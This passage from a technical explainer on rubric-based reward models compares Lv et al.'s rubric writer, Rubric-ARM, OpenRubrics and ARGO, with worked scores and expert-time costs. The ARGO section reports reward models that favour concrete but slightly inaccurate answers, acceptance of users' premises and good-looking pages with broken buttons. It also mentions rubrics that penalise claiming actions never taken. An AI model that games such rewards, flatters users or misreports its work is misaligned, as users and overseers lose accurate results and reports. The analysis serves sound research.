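Lv and colleagues wanted their annotators only to choose the better of two research reports, but still needed a rubric for each question. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write the rubrics and used the annotators' choices to decide which rubrics were good.

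If doctors had preferred response B, which recommends 150 mEq, to response A, which recommends 780 mEq, one training step on the bicarbonate question would work as follows.

1. The rubric writer sees only the question and produces eight rubrics. Real ones have 7 to 20 criteria, but here are two of the eight with just two each. Rubric 1 asks whether the response shows every step of the calculation (weight 3) and quotes the patient's weight and blood values (weight 2). Rubric 2 asks whether it gives a safe dose for the first four hours (weight 5) and shows every step (weight 3).
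2. A judge rates each response on each criterion from 1 to 10, and a formula converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose A earns 1 for its steps, 1 for its values and 0 for its dose, while B earns 0.33, 0 and 1.
3. The weighted average gives each response one score per rubric. Under Rubric 1, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.20. Under Rubric 2, A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.75.
4. A rubric earns $R_{\text{pref}} = +1$ if the doctors' choice scores higher and $-1$ otherwise. Rubric 1 earns $-1$ and Rubric 2 earns $+1$.
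5. A language model rates each rubric's coverage and logic from 0 to 4, which gives $R_{\text{llm}}$. The format term $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is $-1$ if a program can't read the rubric and 0 otherwise. The total is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{llm}} + R_{\text{fmt}}$$

6. GRPO updates the rubric writer from the eight totals.

The doctors' choice can change the total by at most 2, while the language model's rating can change it by 4. A polished rubric that favors the wrong response can therefore score higher than a rough one that favors the right response. In practice, though, training on the choices helped more than training on the ratings. Rubric writers trained only on the ratings agreed with the annotators on 61.5% of held-out pairs, compared with 64.8% for those trained only on the choices and 65.7% for those trained on both. With about 565 test pairs, the difference between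 using the choices alone and using both is well within chance.

After training the rubric writer, the team used its rubrics to train Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model that writes research reports. The last column below is the model's score on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Source of the criteria | Agreement with annotators | DeepResearch Bench score |
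|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | – | 41.8 |
| One fixed general rubric | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, from the question alone | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Model trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Model trained on the annotators' choices | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The fixed rubric was no better than guessing at picking the report that people preferred. The inferred criteria raised the policy's score by almost six points more than GPT-5's criteria did, which is the clearest sign here that expert choices can improve machine-written rubrics. The comparison has one run per row and no human readers.

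Two annotators agreed 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues describe as a practical upper limit for the rubric writer. The real limit is higher because the test labels are majority votes. Under the earlier model of random slips, a rubric that always identified the better report would match about 92% of these labels.

The method's value per hour of expert time is hard to judge for two reasons. The team didn't train an ordinary reward model on the same 5,651 labeled pairs, so it's unclear whether turning choices into criteria makes better use of them than the usual method. They also used the annotators' written reasons only for quality control, so the rubric writer had to guess at reasons the experts had already given.

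Labeling the dataset took about 3,500 hours, at three labels per pair and 12.5 minutes per label. Writing a rubric for each question would have taken about 17,000 hours, at three hours per question. The savings could grow, because the trained model can write rubrics for questions that nobody has labeled. In this study, however, the policy trained only on questions that already had labels.

#### Training the judge on the same labels

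A good rubric helps little if the judge applies it badly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, present Rubric-ARM, which alternates between training a judge and a rubric writer on the same preference pairs. While the rubric writer stays fixed, the judge earns a reward for choosing the response the label favors. Then the judge stays fixed, and the rubric writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to that choice. The judge goes first because a weak judge gives the rubric writer unreliable feedback. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on ranking benchmarks from 74.8% to 72.4%.

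In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues collected the training data, 35,700 prompts with response pairs from public datasets. Their own system, Rubric-RM, learned to write and apply rubrics by imitation alone. The table compares policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on the pairs each system chose.

| System choosing the pairs | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
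|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Machine-written checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

Rubric-ARM matched or beat the better of Skywork and the checklists almost everywhere. This suggests that learning criteria from preferences can combine the checklists' strength on instructions with Skywork's strength on general requests. Its lead over Skywork on AlpacaEval shrinks to one point after the length adjustment. Xu and colleagues took several rows from earlier papers. When they ran the checklist policy on InFoBench themselves, it scored 81.5 instead of 84.1, so gaps of two or three points between rows may come from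 differences in testing.

The team also tried GRPO. The judge compared each sampled response with one fixed response from the same policy, once in each order, so the reward could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The policy scored 56.2 on AlpacaEval, compared with 53.2 when trained with RM-R1, a reward model that reasons before it chooses. With only three possible rewards, ties would be common in a group of 16 responses, which may limit how long this kind of training stays useful.

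None of this took new expert hours. OpenRubrics had no human labels for its science and medical questions. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters wrote the answers, and two existing reward models picked the best and worst. If every answer to the bicarbonate question recommended 780 mEq, comparing them would never produce a criterion about the safe dose. Rubric-ARM trained only on the general prompts, so its results don't show how well the method would work with doctors' labels.

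#### Criteria that restate the labels

Criteria inferred from labels can repeat errors in the labels. The OpenRubrics method gives a language model both responses and the label showing which one was preferred. The model writes criteria that explain the preference, then uses them to judge the same pair, and the method keeps the rubric only if the judgment matches the label. This removes rubrics that contradict the label, but it can't detect a wrong label. If a tired annotator had chosen response A, the model could write "recommends the full calculated deficit", the rubric would pass the check, and training would reward the dangerous dose.

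OpenAI researchers use the same tendency to find out what a reward model has learned. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), which searches for one rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices across a whole domain. At each step, a policy writes candidate rubrics and a judge applies them to pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then favors the rubrics that agree most with the reward model, and the system rewrites the policy's instructions based on what worked.

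A reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary users led to a rubric that rewarded concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" came with it, and rewarded accepting the user's premise over questioning it. A reward model trained on the preferences of people who knew OpenAI's policies well led to a rubric that put more weight on accuracy, following instructions and not claiming to have taken actions that never happened. In a test on web pages, the reward model preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons didn't work.

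An expert could read such a rubric in a few minutes and object to a bad criterion, while finding the same bias in the raw labels might require reading hundreds of pairs. But Sodhi and colleagues did not train a policy on the rubrics, and they say it is unclear whether deleting a bad criterion would remove the behavior from a trained policy. A rubric for a whole domain also can't include the dose for one patient.

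ARGO works better when it learns from a reward model than from individual labels. Rubrics trained on the reward model's choices reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' own labels. The researchers think the reward model averages out noise in people's choices. If the reward model's choices also served as the correct answers in this test, as they did in the main results, the comparison favors the rubrics trained on those choices. A team with only a few hundred expert labels would probably have no reliable reward model to learn from.

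### Expert time per scored response

The next table applies the formula from the start of this section to the methods, with 16 responses per prompt and two passes, so $R$ is 32. It uses times of half an hour to write a rubric and 10 minutes to correct one, the guesses above for a seed set of 3,000 rubrics, and 5,651 pairs with three labels each at 419 seconds per label. It leaves out the time spent writing prompts.

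| Method | 3,500 prompts | 50,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write every rubric | 56 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Experts correct every machine draft | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Seed set, existing judge | 48 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Seed set, judge trained on experts' gradings | 79 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Labeled pairs, model infers the criteria | 63 seconds | 4.4 seconds |

With 3,500 prompts, correcting drafts takes the least expert time. A seed set of 3,000 rubrics saves very little because experts have written almost as many rubrics as the run needs, and inferring criteria from labels takes longer than writing the rubrics. With 50,000 prompts, the seed set and the labeled pairs take much less expert time than correcting drafts, because experts do most of the work for them before training starts.

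The table assumes that experts never look at the machine's work again, but checking a small sample takes little time. If 5% of the machine's rubrics contain a dangerous error, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed rubric, and reading 60 rubrics at 10 minutes each takes 10 hours. The expert should also check some of the judge's verdicts in the same sample. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, where people graded responses to 500 expert prompts and 500 general ones, AI judges agreed with them less on the expert prompts (an average of 0.768 against 0.811, where 0.5 is guessing).

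Finding errors in a sample doesn't fix the errors in the other rubrics. At a 5% error rate, 50,000 rubrics would include 2,500 dangerous ones, and reading all 50,000 would take about 8,300 hours, several times as long as writing the seed set. It would take less time for experts to correct the errors in the sample, look for a pattern, and write new seed rubrics on the topics where the model failed. The team could then retrain the rubric writer and check a fresh sample of 60.
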